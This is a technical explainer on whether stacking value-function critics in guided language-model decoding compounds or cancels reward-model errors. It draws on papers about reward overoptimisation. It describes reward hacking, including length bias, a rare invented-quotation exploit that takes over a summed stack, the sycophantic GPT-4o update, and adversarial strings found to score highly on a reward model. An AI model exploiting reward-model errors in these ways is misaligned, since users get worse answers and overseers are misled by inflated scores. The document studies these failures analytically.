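# Do stacked value functions compound reward model errors or cancel them?

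## Reward models, value functions and the two kinds of error

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and developers can change what it writes without retraining it. One method adds a second network, usually a smaller one, that reads the unfinished response with each candidate for the next token and predicts how good the finished response will be. The sampler then favours the candidates with better predictions. In reinforcement learning, this kind of predictor is called a value function, or critic. What counts as "good" is defined by a third network, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses.

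A critic of this kind is trained only on responses from the unsteered model, but it has to score text from the steered one. The natural fix is a second round, in which the steered model writes new responses, the same reward model scores them, and another critic is trained on the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, repeated this process on a dialogue task. The average reward-model score was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three, when they stopped. GPT-4, as a judge, preferred the steered responses to the unsteered ones 77.52% of the time. This is some evidence that people would prefer them too, but it doesn't show whether later rounds improved on earlier ones.

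If someone continued to ten rounds, the tenth critic could make the responses better or worse in human judgment. The reward model labels every round, and it had some mistakes from the start. Each new critic might push the responses further towards those mistakes, much as boosting (building a predictor by adding simple predictors, each aimed at the mistakes of those before it) can end up fitting wrong labels. Or the critics might err in different directions, so that their errors average out.

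### From preferences to a reward model

Given a prompt and an unfinished response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing the next step is a policy. The unsteered model is the base policy, written π_0.

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training from human feedback, gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says what it does to short wavelengths; the other waves vaguely at light, the atmosphere and physics. The annotator picks the first. To turn many such picks into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden number r and sets

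P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it a 95% chance. The reward model is a network trained to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because these probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

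*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the formula captures which response people prefer but not by how much, so the learned score can be arbitrarily far from the right one even when the fit is perfect. That seems correct when annotators always agree, because the fit then keeps improving as the scores move further apart. When annotators disagree at the rates the formula assumes, the size of the gap between scores can be calculated from those rates. For example, a 73 to 27 split corresponds to a gap of about one.

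The gold reward, r, is the quality people want. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, r̂ = r + e, where e is the reward error. Nobody can measure r directly, so experimenters often use a large reward model in its place. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as gold and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, they sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. Using a large model as gold makes e measurable, but the gold reward is then itself a model of what people want.

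### Scoring a response before it is finished

A reward model gives a finished response a score, called the proxy reward. A value function V(s) is the average proxy reward of the finished response when a given policy continues from the partial response s. For example, if the continuations of a partial response earn 0, 1 and 2 equally often, its value is 1.

Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, scored each completed response with the reward model, and assigned that score to every partial response within it. They then trained the critic by minimising squared error, which pulls its prediction towards the average final score of similar partial responses. Most long partial responses appear only once in such data, so the critic depends heavily on generalising between them. The value of a partial response also depends on which policy finishes it, so a critic trained on responses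 from π_0 predicts the final score if π_0 finishes, and a critic from a later round predicts the final score if the steered policy does.

### Steering with one critic

The rule for using a critic appears in Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*:

π(next token) ∝ π_0(next token) · exp(β · V(response so far + next token)).

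The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to sum to 1. β sets how much weight the critic gets. When β is zero, the base policy is unchanged. As β grows, probability shifts towards the token with the highest critic score. Users can change β while the model is running, without new training.

The exponential comes from a trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which measures how far the steered policy π has moved from the base policy π_0. KL divergence is the average of log(π(response)/π_0(response)) over responses drawn from π, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If π always gives a response that π_0 would give half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. It is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies can change the result, and it is infinite if π produces anything that π_0 never would. The steered policy's next-token probabilities are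 chosen to maximise expected value minus 1/β times the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero for each token gives log(π/π_0) = βV plus a constant, which is the steering rule.

Han and colleagues derive the rule by treating each token choice separately. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the exact solution for whole responses, which multiplies π_0(response) by exp(β · r̂(response)). Expressed token by token, this solution replaces the plain average in V with (1/β) · log of the average of exp(βr̂), which gives more weight to continuations with high r̂. The two versions of V are nearly equal when β is small.

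This example applies the rule to one step, using invented numbers. The prompt is again the one about the sky. The base policy opens with "The" 50% of the time, "Sunlight" 20% and "Basically" 30%, and the critic gives these openings values of 1, 2 and −1. The last two columns assume that π_0 writes the rest of the response after the first token.

| β | "The" | "Sunlight" | "Basically" | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
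|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 1.43 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.3% | 1.74 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | under 0.01% | 1.96 | 1.39 |

For β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.5 · e¹ = 1.36, 0.2 · e² = 1.48 and 0.3 · e⁻¹ = 0.11. Dividing each by their sum, 2.95, gives the second row. As β grows, further increases add less and less reward per unit of added divergence.

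### Reward error and critic error

Critic number k in a stack can be wrong about a partial response s for two separate reasons:

V_k(s) = (average of r after s) + (average of e after s) + ε_k(s).

The averages are over possible completions of the response by the policy that generated critic k's training data. The middle term is reward error, which the critic learns from its labels. The last term, ε_k, is critic error, the difference between the critic's output and the value it was trained to predict.

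Length is the standard example of reward error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a solution can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. It compared incorrect solutions (184 words on average) with concise (171 words) and padded (477 words) versions of correct ones. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance at scoring the correct solution higher when it was concise, but usually did so when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to reduce length bias, made the opposite error and penalised padding. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated bluntly than when they were hedged.

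Han and colleagues trained their chat critic on scores from that same DeBERTa model. A perfect critic would have predicted exactly any bonus that model gives for length. More data, a bigger critic or another round does not reduce e, because e is fixed by the labeller, which makes the same mistake on the same response whichever critic led to it. How often the policy writes responses with a large e does change between rounds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the link between length and score reflects real information in the longer answer, and that part belongs to r rather than e.

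Critic error is specific to one fitted network. When Han and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 32,000 to 64,000 to 96,000, the critic's squared error on held-out data fell from 0.852 to 0.811 to 0.676, and the reward of the steered model rose from 0.287 to 0.355 to 0.411. In an earlier design with a separate output for every token in the vocabulary, rare tokens got so few updates that their values were close to arbitrary. They dropped this design, and their final method applies the critic only to the tokens that are most likely under π_0.

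The exponential magnifies the effect of a mistake about a rare token. Suppose there is a fourth opening, "Picture", which π_0 uses 1% of the time and whose completions earn an average proxy reward of 1. A critic trained on almost no such responses might estimate its value at 4. With β = 2, the probability of "Picture" then jumps from 1% to about 67%, whereas an accurate critic would have lowered it to 0.5%. But two thirds of the responses in the next round now open with "Picture", and the reward model scores them at about 1, so the second critic has plenty of data that can correct the mistake. Now suppose that "Sunlight" leads to long lectures, which the reward model scores at 2 only because it overrates length. Collecting more of these responses doesn't correct the error, because the reward model gives them all the same inflated score.

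### Two meanings of "compound"

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation keeps raising proxy reward while gold reward stalls or falls. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that this differs from overfitting because the policy gets better at earning proxy reward even on new prompts, while that reward diverges from the real goal.

The sky example shows this pattern if the reward model is right about "The" and "Basically" but the gold value of "Sunlight" is 0, because the user asked for one sentence. As β goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 4, expected proxy reward climbs from 0.60 to 1.96, as in the table, while expected gold reward rises from 0.20 to 0.42, then falls to 0.25 and 0.04. Mild steering helps because it mostly removes the vague "Basically" answers. Once those are gone, more steering only replaces good "The" answers with overrated "Sunlight" ones.

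Lambert's real-world example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after three days because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. Its training used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it did well in offline tests. The update used ordinary reinforcement learning rather than a stack of critics, but it had the same kind of gap between proxy and gold.

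Saying that a stack compounds the reward model's errors may mean that exploitation grows, with the policy moving further each round towards responses the reward model overrates. This can happen without any critic getting worse. In the example, the critic rates "Sunlight" one point above "The", a lead made up of −1 from gold reward and +2 from reward error. Adding an identical second critic at the same weight increases the lead to two points, −2 from gold reward and +4 from error. The proportions of gold reward and error are unchanged, but the probability of "Sunlight" rises from 50% to 75% and expected gold reward drops from 0.42 to 0.25, because the second critic has in effect doubled β.

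The claim may also be that the share of error in the steering signal grows. This share can change even if ten critics are each weighted by a tenth, which keeps the overall push the same size. If the later critics learn mainly what the earlier ones left over, and most of that is error, the share rises with each round. If the critics' separate errors point in different directions, the share falls, though never below what the reward model itself contributes. How the critics are combined therefore matters as much as how many there are. The scores of 2.82, 3.1 and 3.15 cannot distinguish between these cases, because they come from the reward model and include its error.

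## Four ways to build a stack of critics

Value Augmented Sampling, which Han and colleagues published in 2024, trains only one critic, on responses from the base policy π_0, so it needs no rule for combining critics. They stopped at one deliberately. In the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy and the critic learn together, so the critic's target moves whenever the policy changes, and the critic's mistakes then distort the next change to the policy. Han and colleagues conjecture that this circularity is why such methods often settle on poor solutions. Value Augmented Sampling keeps π_0 frozen, so its critic's target doesn't move.

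Value Augmented Sampling trains its critic with TD(λ), which fits each prediction to a blend of the final score and the critic's own predictions for later tokens. During steering, the critic scores only the likeliest tokens (20 of them in the summarisation tests), and every other token gets the average of those scores. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting summaries won 60.1% of comparisons against PPO's and 49.1% against those from best-of-128, which needs much more computation because it samples 128 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score. When the reward was for conciseness, PPO earned more proxy reward than Value Augmented Sampling but still lost the GPT-4 comparison, so optimising harder for the proxy can make outputs worse even without a stack.

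In one experiment, Han and colleagues added together three critics that each predicted a different reward: one for sticking to the source text, one for capturing the main ideas and one for conciseness. Adding them works because value is linear in reward, so the critic for a sum of rewards is the sum of the separate critics. In a stack, all the critics predict the same reward, so adding three of them gives a critic for three times that reward.

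*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) also uses a single critic, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces. The case for stacking more critics rests on an old theorem, which *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) restates. A new policy that always picks the action with the highest value under a policy π does at least as well as π from every starting point. The new policy has its own value function, so one can repeat the step. However, the theorem assumes an exact value function, and its guarantee applies only to the reward that function predicts, which here is the proxy reward, including its errors.

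### One loop, four rules

Every stack in this section repeats the same loop. In round k, the current policy π_{k−1} generates responses, the reward model scores them, a new critic V_k is trained on the scores, and the developer builds the next policy π_k. The stacks differ in what V_k predicts and how π_k uses it. The last column of the table gives B, the total weight on the proxy reward in the exponent, assuming the critics roughly agree.

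| Stack | What critic k learns to predict | Policy after K rounds (before rescaling) | Total weight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Final score if π_{k−1} finishes | π_0 · exp(β(V_1 + … + V_K)) | Kβ |
| Replacing | Final score if π_{k−1} finishes | π_0 · exp(βV_K) | β |
| Residual | That score minus the sum of the earlier critics | π_0 · exp(β(V_1 + … + V_K)) | β |
| Pooled | Final score if π_{k−1} finishes | π_0 · exp(β · average or lowest of V_1, …, V_K) | β |

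A developer builds a summed stack by treating each steered policy as the new base. After one round, π_1 is π_0 · exp(βV_1). Steering π_1 with a second critic multiplies it by exp(βV_2), so the exponents add. Ten gentle rounds at β = 0.5 therefore add up to a strong push, with a total β of about 5. With exact critics, proxy reward cannot fall from one round to the next, because each round shifts the current policy towards tokens with high value under that same policy. But nothing in the rule stops the policy from drifting towards the responses with the highest r̂.

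Other reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Politex (2019) and *StaQ* (2025), also use summed stacks. These stacks take a lot of compute to run. Han and colleagues estimate that steering takes one run of π_0 per token, plus one run of the critic for each token it scores. With 20 scored tokens, a critic an eighth the size of π_0 uses 2.5 times as much compute as π_0, and three summed critics use 7.5 times as much. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025), which studies games among very large populations of agents, avoids the same problem by training one network to mimic the sum of all the past ones.

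In a replacing stack, only the newest critic steers π_0, at the same β as before. An old critic matters only because it helped produce the next one's training data. With exact critics, the policy converges. The value of the last choice in a response is the score of the finished text, which doesn't depend on any policy, so the policy for that choice converges after one round. The policy for the second-to-last choice converges after two rounds, and so on back to the start. The final policy is not quite the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, because V_k includes the future reward under π_{k−1} but not the future divergence.

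A residual stack has the same policy formula as a summed one, but each later critic corrects the total of the earlier ones. If the earlier critics together predict 1.5 for a partial response and the finished response scores 2, the new critic trains on the difference, 0.5. The total still estimates a single reward, so B stays at β. *GB-DQN* (2025) builds value functions this way from neural networks, and *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains* (2016) uses simple predictors such as regression trees. Neither method steers a language model. In the 2016 method, each added predictor also changes which actions the agent tries in later episodes, so it affects the data as well as the estimate.

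When every critic fits perfectly, a residual stack gives the same policy as a replacing one, because the second critic learns the new value minus V_1, and adding V_1 back gives the new value. Many residual methods shrink each correction by some factor before adding it. With perfect fits and a factor of one half, the sum after two rounds is the average of the old and new values, as in a pooled stack. These equivalences no longer hold when the fits are imperfect or the developer chooses a different factor.

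Averaging K critics gives each a weight of β/K. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, since a token scores high only if every critic scores it high. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) does something close to pooling within a single network. Its value model uses an ensemble-style branch to learn a spread of possible values for each partial solution, and the search takes that spread into account. The critics in all these methods learn from one labeller. Pooling reward models, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse as a defence against reward hacking, changes the labels themselves.

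### The same two critics under each rule

An example adapted from the criticism of one-critic steering in *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the rules differ. A model, π_0, has two ways to start on a problem and picks each half the time. The routine start always scores 0.1. The ambitious start leads to a second choice, where π_0 takes the right step 5% of the time and scores 1, and otherwise scores 0.

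Under π_0 the ambitious start has a value of only 0.05, so a perfect critic for π_0 ranks it below the routine one. But that critic also guides the second choice, and with β = 4 it raises the chance of the right step from 5% to 74%. When π_1 generates the next round's responses, the ambitious start has an average value of 0.74, which a perfect second critic learns. The table shows what happens to these two critics under each rule. The last row is the exact solution, the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus a quarter of the KL divergence.

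| Policy (β = 4) | Ambitious start | Right step after it | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 5% | 0.075 | 0 |
| First critic only | 45% | 74% | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Two critics, summed | 91% | 99% | 0.92 | 3.09 |
| Two critics, replacing or residual | 93% | 74% | 0.70 | 1.98 |
| Two critics, averaged | 77% | 74% | 0.59 | 1.42 |
| Two critics, lowest score | 45% | 74% | 0.39 | 0.75 |
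| Exact solution | 71% | 74% | 0.56 | 1.28 |

The second round corrects the first critic, which was right about π_0 but wrong about what the steered policy could achieve. Every rule uses the new information except taking the lowest score, which keeps the first critic's 0.05 because it is lower than 0.74. Replacing overshoots, and its trade-off between reward and divergence comes to 0.20, no better than the first critic's, compared with 0.24 for the exact solution. The average does well here, at 0.236, only by luck.

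A third round would leave the replacing stack unchanged, because both choices have settled, but it would bring the summed stack to an expected proxy reward of 0.998 and a divergence of 3.66 nats. The summed stack produces the most responses with a score of 1, so it is the most effective if that score reflects real quality, but it also produces the most wrongly scored responses if the reward model is wrong about them.

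### Iterative Value Refinement

The dialogue experiment with scores of 2.82, 3.1 and 3.15 used Iterative Value Refinement, a method Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the first round, the base policy writes four responses per prompt, and a critic trains on their scores. In the second, the policy steered by that critic, with β = 2, writes four new responses per prompt, and the critic trains on their scores. Liu and colleagues normally stop after two rounds.

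Their paper leaves it unclear whether the critics replace one another or add up. Equation 9 defines the steered policy as the original model times exp(βV), where V is the current critic, so each new critic replaces the last. Algorithm 1 multiplies a policy called π_base by exp(βV) and then overwrites π_base with the result. Read literally, this sums the critics, because π_base already contains V_1 on the second pass and the result is π_0 · exp(β(V_1 + V_2)). With β = 2 throughout, the critics would have a total weight of 2 after two rounds under Equation 9 and about 4 under Algorithm 1.

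Liu and colleagues probably replaced the old critic in each round. Their algorithm returns a single value function, and they warn that training compute grows with the number of rounds but mention no such growth for steering. A summed stack would have to keep every old critic and run all of them for each response. Still, this is an inference from what the paper leaves out, and implementing Algorithm 1 as written would produce a different system.

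For dialogue, Liu and colleagues used a base policy of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They built both the reward model and the critic on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They tested on 300 conversations and ran every experiment with five random seeds. After one round of training, their critic beat Value Augmented Sampling, which scored roughly 2.7. A second round added about 0.3 points on dialogue but only about 0.05 on a summarisation task, where the base policy scored 3.2, one round raised this to 4.25, and two rounds raised it to 4.3.

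These scores come from a beam search rather than the sampling rule in Equation 9. The search keeps several partial responses, extends each with several short blocks of text, and retains the candidates with the highest critic scores. It has no β and ignores the KL constraint. So the rise from 2.82 to 3.15 could partly reflect responses that lie further from the base policy, and we can't determine how much further from the scores alone.

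Liu and colleagues did control for divergence when they compared their method with others. In dialogue, at a token-level KL divergence of 0.3, their critic reached a reward of 1.75 after two rounds, against 1.5 for Value Augmented Sampling. In summarisation, the rewards of the competing critic-based methods fell once the divergence passed 0.4, while Iterative Value Refinement reached about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8. These are proxy rewards, so errors in the reward model can't explain why they fell. Either the competing critics predicted badly on text unlike their training data, or their predictions about π_0 were a poor guide to what the steered policy would do, as in the two-choice example. Training on steered responses should help with both problems.

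The experiments are much less informative about reward error, because the reward model that labelled the training data also produced every reward in these plots. The main outside check on the dialogue results is a GPT-4 comparison with the base policy, in which the finished system had a win rate of 77.52%, against 68.49% for Value Augmented Sampling. Liu and colleagues describe this as a sanity check and base their main conclusions on reward and KL divergence. They don't report win rates for the separate rounds.

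Even the nine-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of a second round. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method used eight times as much training compute as Value Augmented Sampling, as expected with four responses per prompt instead of one and two rounds instead of one. The extra responses in the first round could account for much of the lead. A GPT-4 comparison after each round, with the KL divergence held fixed, would have separated the effect of the extra responses from that of the second round. It would also have shown whether the third round's extra 0.05 made the responses any better for a reader.

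Two further experiments tested critics on policies that hadn't generated their training data. In the first, a critic trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model raised the reward of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by similar amounts (11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 points). The second used requests designed to trick a model into harmful answers. Liu and colleagues trained one critic on responses from a safety-trained Llama-3-8B and another on responses from an uncensored version of it. The critic trained on the uncensored model's responses worked better on both models. When it steered the uncensored model, 86.17% of responses were safe, against 81.04% with the other critic, a gap of about ten of the 200 test prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic learned more from the uncensored model's responses because they were more varied. If so, a critic doesn't always learn best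 from the policy it will steer.

### Q♯ and a fixed target

In the summed, replacing and pooled stacks, each new critic has a new target, because a different policy finishes the responses. Zhou and colleagues designed Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp") to train on text from steered policies while keeping the target fixed. For each training example, the current steered policy writes the response up to a random position, and π_0 writes the rest. The final score is then a sample of what π_0 achieves from a partial response that the steered policy wrote. The critic trains on the samples from all rounds so far. Later rounds change which partial responses it sees, but the correct value for each one stays the same.

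The exact solution can be calculated from the scores of responses that π_0 finishes. The two-choice example showed that their plain average isn't enough, but (1/β) · log of the average of exp(βr̂) is. Q♯, by Zhou and colleagues, therefore trains the critic to predict the whole distribution of final scores, which determines this quantity for any β. In the two-choice example, a perfect critic of this kind would produce the last row of the table after one round, and further rounds would change nothing. Q♯ is closest to a replacing stack, since only the newest critic steers and the total weight stays at β, but it pools the data from different rounds.

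Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a slightly modified version, the steered policy's total shortfall from the exact solution over K rounds grows no faster than √K, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The shortfall is measured in reward minus KL divergence divided by β. If π_0's completions from any given point have similar scores, the total grows only logarithmically.

The proof has three main assumptions:

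- The next state follows with certainty from the current state and the chosen token. This always holds for text, because writing a token just appends it.
- The critic's architecture is able to represent the true distribution of scores. The technical name for this is realizability.
- The learning procedure has low regret: over many rounds, its total prediction loss is not much greater than that of the true distribution. Training a large network by gradient descent need not satisfy this.

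The bound can also be very loose. It is proportional to the size of the model's vocabulary, and when answers are scored only as right or wrong, it grows as π_0's chance of success shrinks, so it is weak on problems that π_0 almost never solves. The bound also applies only to the reward used to label the data. If a learned reward model supplied the labels, Q♯ would converge to the best policy for r̂, and fixing the target would not reduce e.

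The main experiments avoid that issue because the reward was whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer. Zhou and colleagues used a critic with about 1 billion parameters, two rounds, and β = 10. They compared Q♯ with a baseline that steers by the plain average, as Han and colleagues do.

| Test | Measure | Base policy | Plain average | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems), Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
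| | KL divergence | – | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| MATH (competition problems), Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| | KL divergence | – | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gains in accuracy over the baseline are small, but the reductions in divergence are large. When Zhou and colleagues increased the steering weight on GSM8K, the baseline eventually did worse than the base policy. Critic error must have played a part, because steering π_0 by its own exact values never lowers expected reward.

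Zhou and colleagues also compared one round of Q♯ with two, on problems held out from training. The second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, and they saw no major improvement from further rounds. Because the target was fixed and the reward had almost no error, the gain must come from a more accurate critic. Some of it may be due to the training data the second round added rather than to steering, since Han and colleagues found that extra data from π_0 alone makes a critic more accurate.

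## Which errors add up and which average out

The second round of Q♯ helped because it made the critic more accurate, and extra rounds can do this in other stacks too. But they never make the reward model more accurate. The simplest case for comparing critic errors with reward model errors is a language model making a single choice among complete responses. The calculation below does not come from a published paper, though several of its steps have published counterparts.

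A complete response leaves nothing to predict. Its value is its proxy reward, whichever policy wrote it, so every critic has the same target and outputs V_k = r + e + ε_k. The exponent of a summed stack then simplifies to

β(V_1 + … + V_K) = B · (r + e + ε̄), with B = βK,

where ε̄ is the average of the K critic errors. Gold reward and reward error are the same in every critic, so they grow in step with K. Critic errors differ from one critic to the next and partly cancel. With nine critics and β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by 1 gets 9 extra points in the exponent. Nine independent critic errors with a standard deviation of 1 typically add up to only about 3. Relative to the rest of the signal, then, independent critic error shrinks as 1/√K, while reward error keeps its full share. Meanwhile the total weight B grows with every critic.

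### The growth of total weight

The result for B also appears in work on other kinds of training loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that learn from their own most popular outputs. Midjourney, for example, shows users four images per prompt, and the ones they pick can end up in the training data of later models. If users choose among many candidates with probability proportional to exp(reward), each round of retraining multiplies the model's distribution by exp(reward). After t rounds, the result is the same as one round of steering with B = t. The loop therefore optimises the reward behind the users' picks, even though the picks are its only information about that reward. In small image experiments, the loop amplified the biases of the reward model used to pick the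 images.

The appendix of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same formula for ordinary reinforcement learning. Training penalises divergence from a reference policy, and a "reset" makes the newly trained policy the next reference. In theory, k rounds of this match a single round with the penalty divided by k. In the experiments, the proxy rewards matched, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller penalty. The formula cannot explain that difference, so the paper looks for the cause in how gradient training proceeds. A stack of critics applies the exponential directly instead of training the policy towards it, so the advantage may not carry over. Still, two procedures with the same formula can differ in true reward when networks only approximate that formula.

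### A Gaussian example

Suppose that, across responses from π_0, the quantities r, e and each ε_k are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_r², σ_e² and σ_ε². If we multiply a normal distribution with variance σ² by exp(Bx) and rescale it, we get the same bell curve moved up by Bσ². Because the exponent is a sum of independent parts, steering moves each part separately:

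- gold gain = Bσ_r²
- proxy gain = B(σ_r² + σ_e²)
- KL divergence = B²(σ_r² + σ_e² + σ_ε²/K)/2

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_0) under the steered policy π. If S = r + e + ε̄ has variance s², then log(π/π_0) is BS minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a normal distribution, that constant is B²s²/2. S averages Bs² under the steered policy, so BS averages B²s², and the KL divergence is B²s² − B²s²/2 = B²s²/2.

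Now set all three variances to 1 and choose β so that the KL divergence is always 8 nats.

| Critics | β for each critic | Total weight B | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 4.62 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Limit of many critics | towards 0 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| No errors of either kind | – | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Averaging four critics instead of using one gives about two thirds of the improvement that an unlimited number would give. Even with an unlimited number, the gap from 2.83 to 4 would remain, because it is due to reward error.

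The gap between proxy and gold gain also widens slightly, from 2.31 to 2.83, even though the KL divergence doesn't change. Critic noise uses up some of that divergence by pushing the policy towards responses that are neither better nor higher-scoring. Averaging critics reduces the noise, so the stack optimises r̂ more effectively, including the parts of r̂ that are wrong. The same divergence therefore yields more gold reward and also more reward error.

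Aouad and colleagues prove that when gold rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than σ_r√(2 · KL), which is 4 in this example. They also prove that the gain can't exceed σ_r√(2 · log(1 + 2m)), where m is the number of human comparisons times the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With m = 1,000, this second ceiling is 3.90, however far the policy moves. Their model is pessimistic in one respect, because in it comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. But the ceiling applies to anything learned from the comparisons, including a stack of critics trained on a reward model that was trained on those comparisons.

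Aouad and colleagues also tested a setup very close to this one-choice case. They reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by exp(βr̂), without a critic. As they trained the reward model on more comparisons, the highest gold gain grew at about the rate their theory predicts.

If the developer instead leaves β at 1 and keeps adding critics, going from one critic to four raises the KL divergence from 1.5 to 18 nats. Gold gain rises from 1 to 4 and proxy gain from 2 to 8, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 4, while gold gain remains half of proxy gain. This stack compounds the reward model's errors in the sense that the policy exploits them four times as much. The errors don't compound in relative terms, though, because reward error stays at half of the proxy gain and critic error makes up a smaller share of the steering signal.

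A developer can observe only part of this. With one critic, the critic's average prediction for the steered responses rises by 3, the reward model's score by 2 and gold reward by 1. With four critics, the figures are 9, 8 and 4. Comparing predictions with scores reveals critic error, which in this example shrinks from a third of the predicted gain to a ninth. A developer who watched only that fraction would conclude that the stack was becoming more trustworthy, since neither the predictions nor the scores reveal that half of the gain in the reward model's score is error.

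The constant half also follows from an identity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If gold reward r and error e are independent and normal, then responses whose proxy reward is x above average have gold reward that is, on average, x · σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_e²) above average. Gao and colleagues point out that gold reward could then never fall as proxy reward rises. In their experiments it eventually fell, so the Gaussian model is incomplete.

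### How gold reward can fall

With exact critics and any distribution of scores, expected gold reward changes with B at a rate equal to the covariance of r and r̂ across the steered policy's responses at that B. It rises as long as higher-scoring responses tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse. Expected proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of r̂, so it never falls. In the Gaussian example, the covariance is always σ_r², so expected gold reward rises without limit as B increases.

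A rare exploit is enough to break this. Suppose that one in 10,000 responses from π_0 contains an invented quotation from an expert. The quotation raises the proxy reward by 2, because the reward model scores it as evidence, but lowers the gold reward by 10. Quality is otherwise normally distributed with variance 1, the reward model scores it correctly, and quotations are equally common in good and bad responses. The critics are exact, and β = 1. Each critic multiplies the odds of a quotation by e², or about 7.4.

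| Critics in a summed stack | Responses with the quotation | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 4% | 3.08 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 23% | 4.46 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 69% | 6.38 | −1.88 |
| 6 | 94% | 7.88 | −3.42 |

Proxy reward and gold reward both rise for the first three rounds. Gold reward then peaks at B ≈ 3.2, when about 5% of responses contain the quotation. After two more rounds, the responses are worse than the base policy's. Gold reward slowly rises again beyond six critics, but only because ordinary quality has no upper limit in this example. Every critic, including the sixth, is exactly right about the proxy reward.

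If the developer averages the critics instead, so that B stays at 1, the quotation appears in 0.07% of responses however many critics there are. Adding critics helps the exploit take over only if it increases the total weight.

Rarity gives only limited protection against an exploit. An exploit with probability p and a proxy advantage of a makes up half of all responses when B is about log(1/p)/a. For the quotation, that is 4.6. An exploit a hundred times rarer, with the same advantage, reaches that share at 6.9, which takes only two or three more critics.

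Exploits are less of a danger, however, when the base policy almost never writes them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports an automated search for token strings that score highly on Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above a typical response from the chat model Llama 2, which would write that string with a probability of around e^−1340. By the same formula, B would have to be at least 700 for the string to take over. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so better ones may exist. But a summed stack with a moderate total weight seems more likely to produce exploits that the base policy already writes now and then, such as flattery or padding, than gibberish that happens to score well.

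Another defence for retraining loops like the one Ferbach and colleagues studied is to mix in reference data from a fixed source every round, which they show keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of that source. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes shift in response to what the model shows them. Training only on the outputs users picked amplified early biases until a single option dominated, but a large enough share of reference data led to one stable outcome from any starting point.

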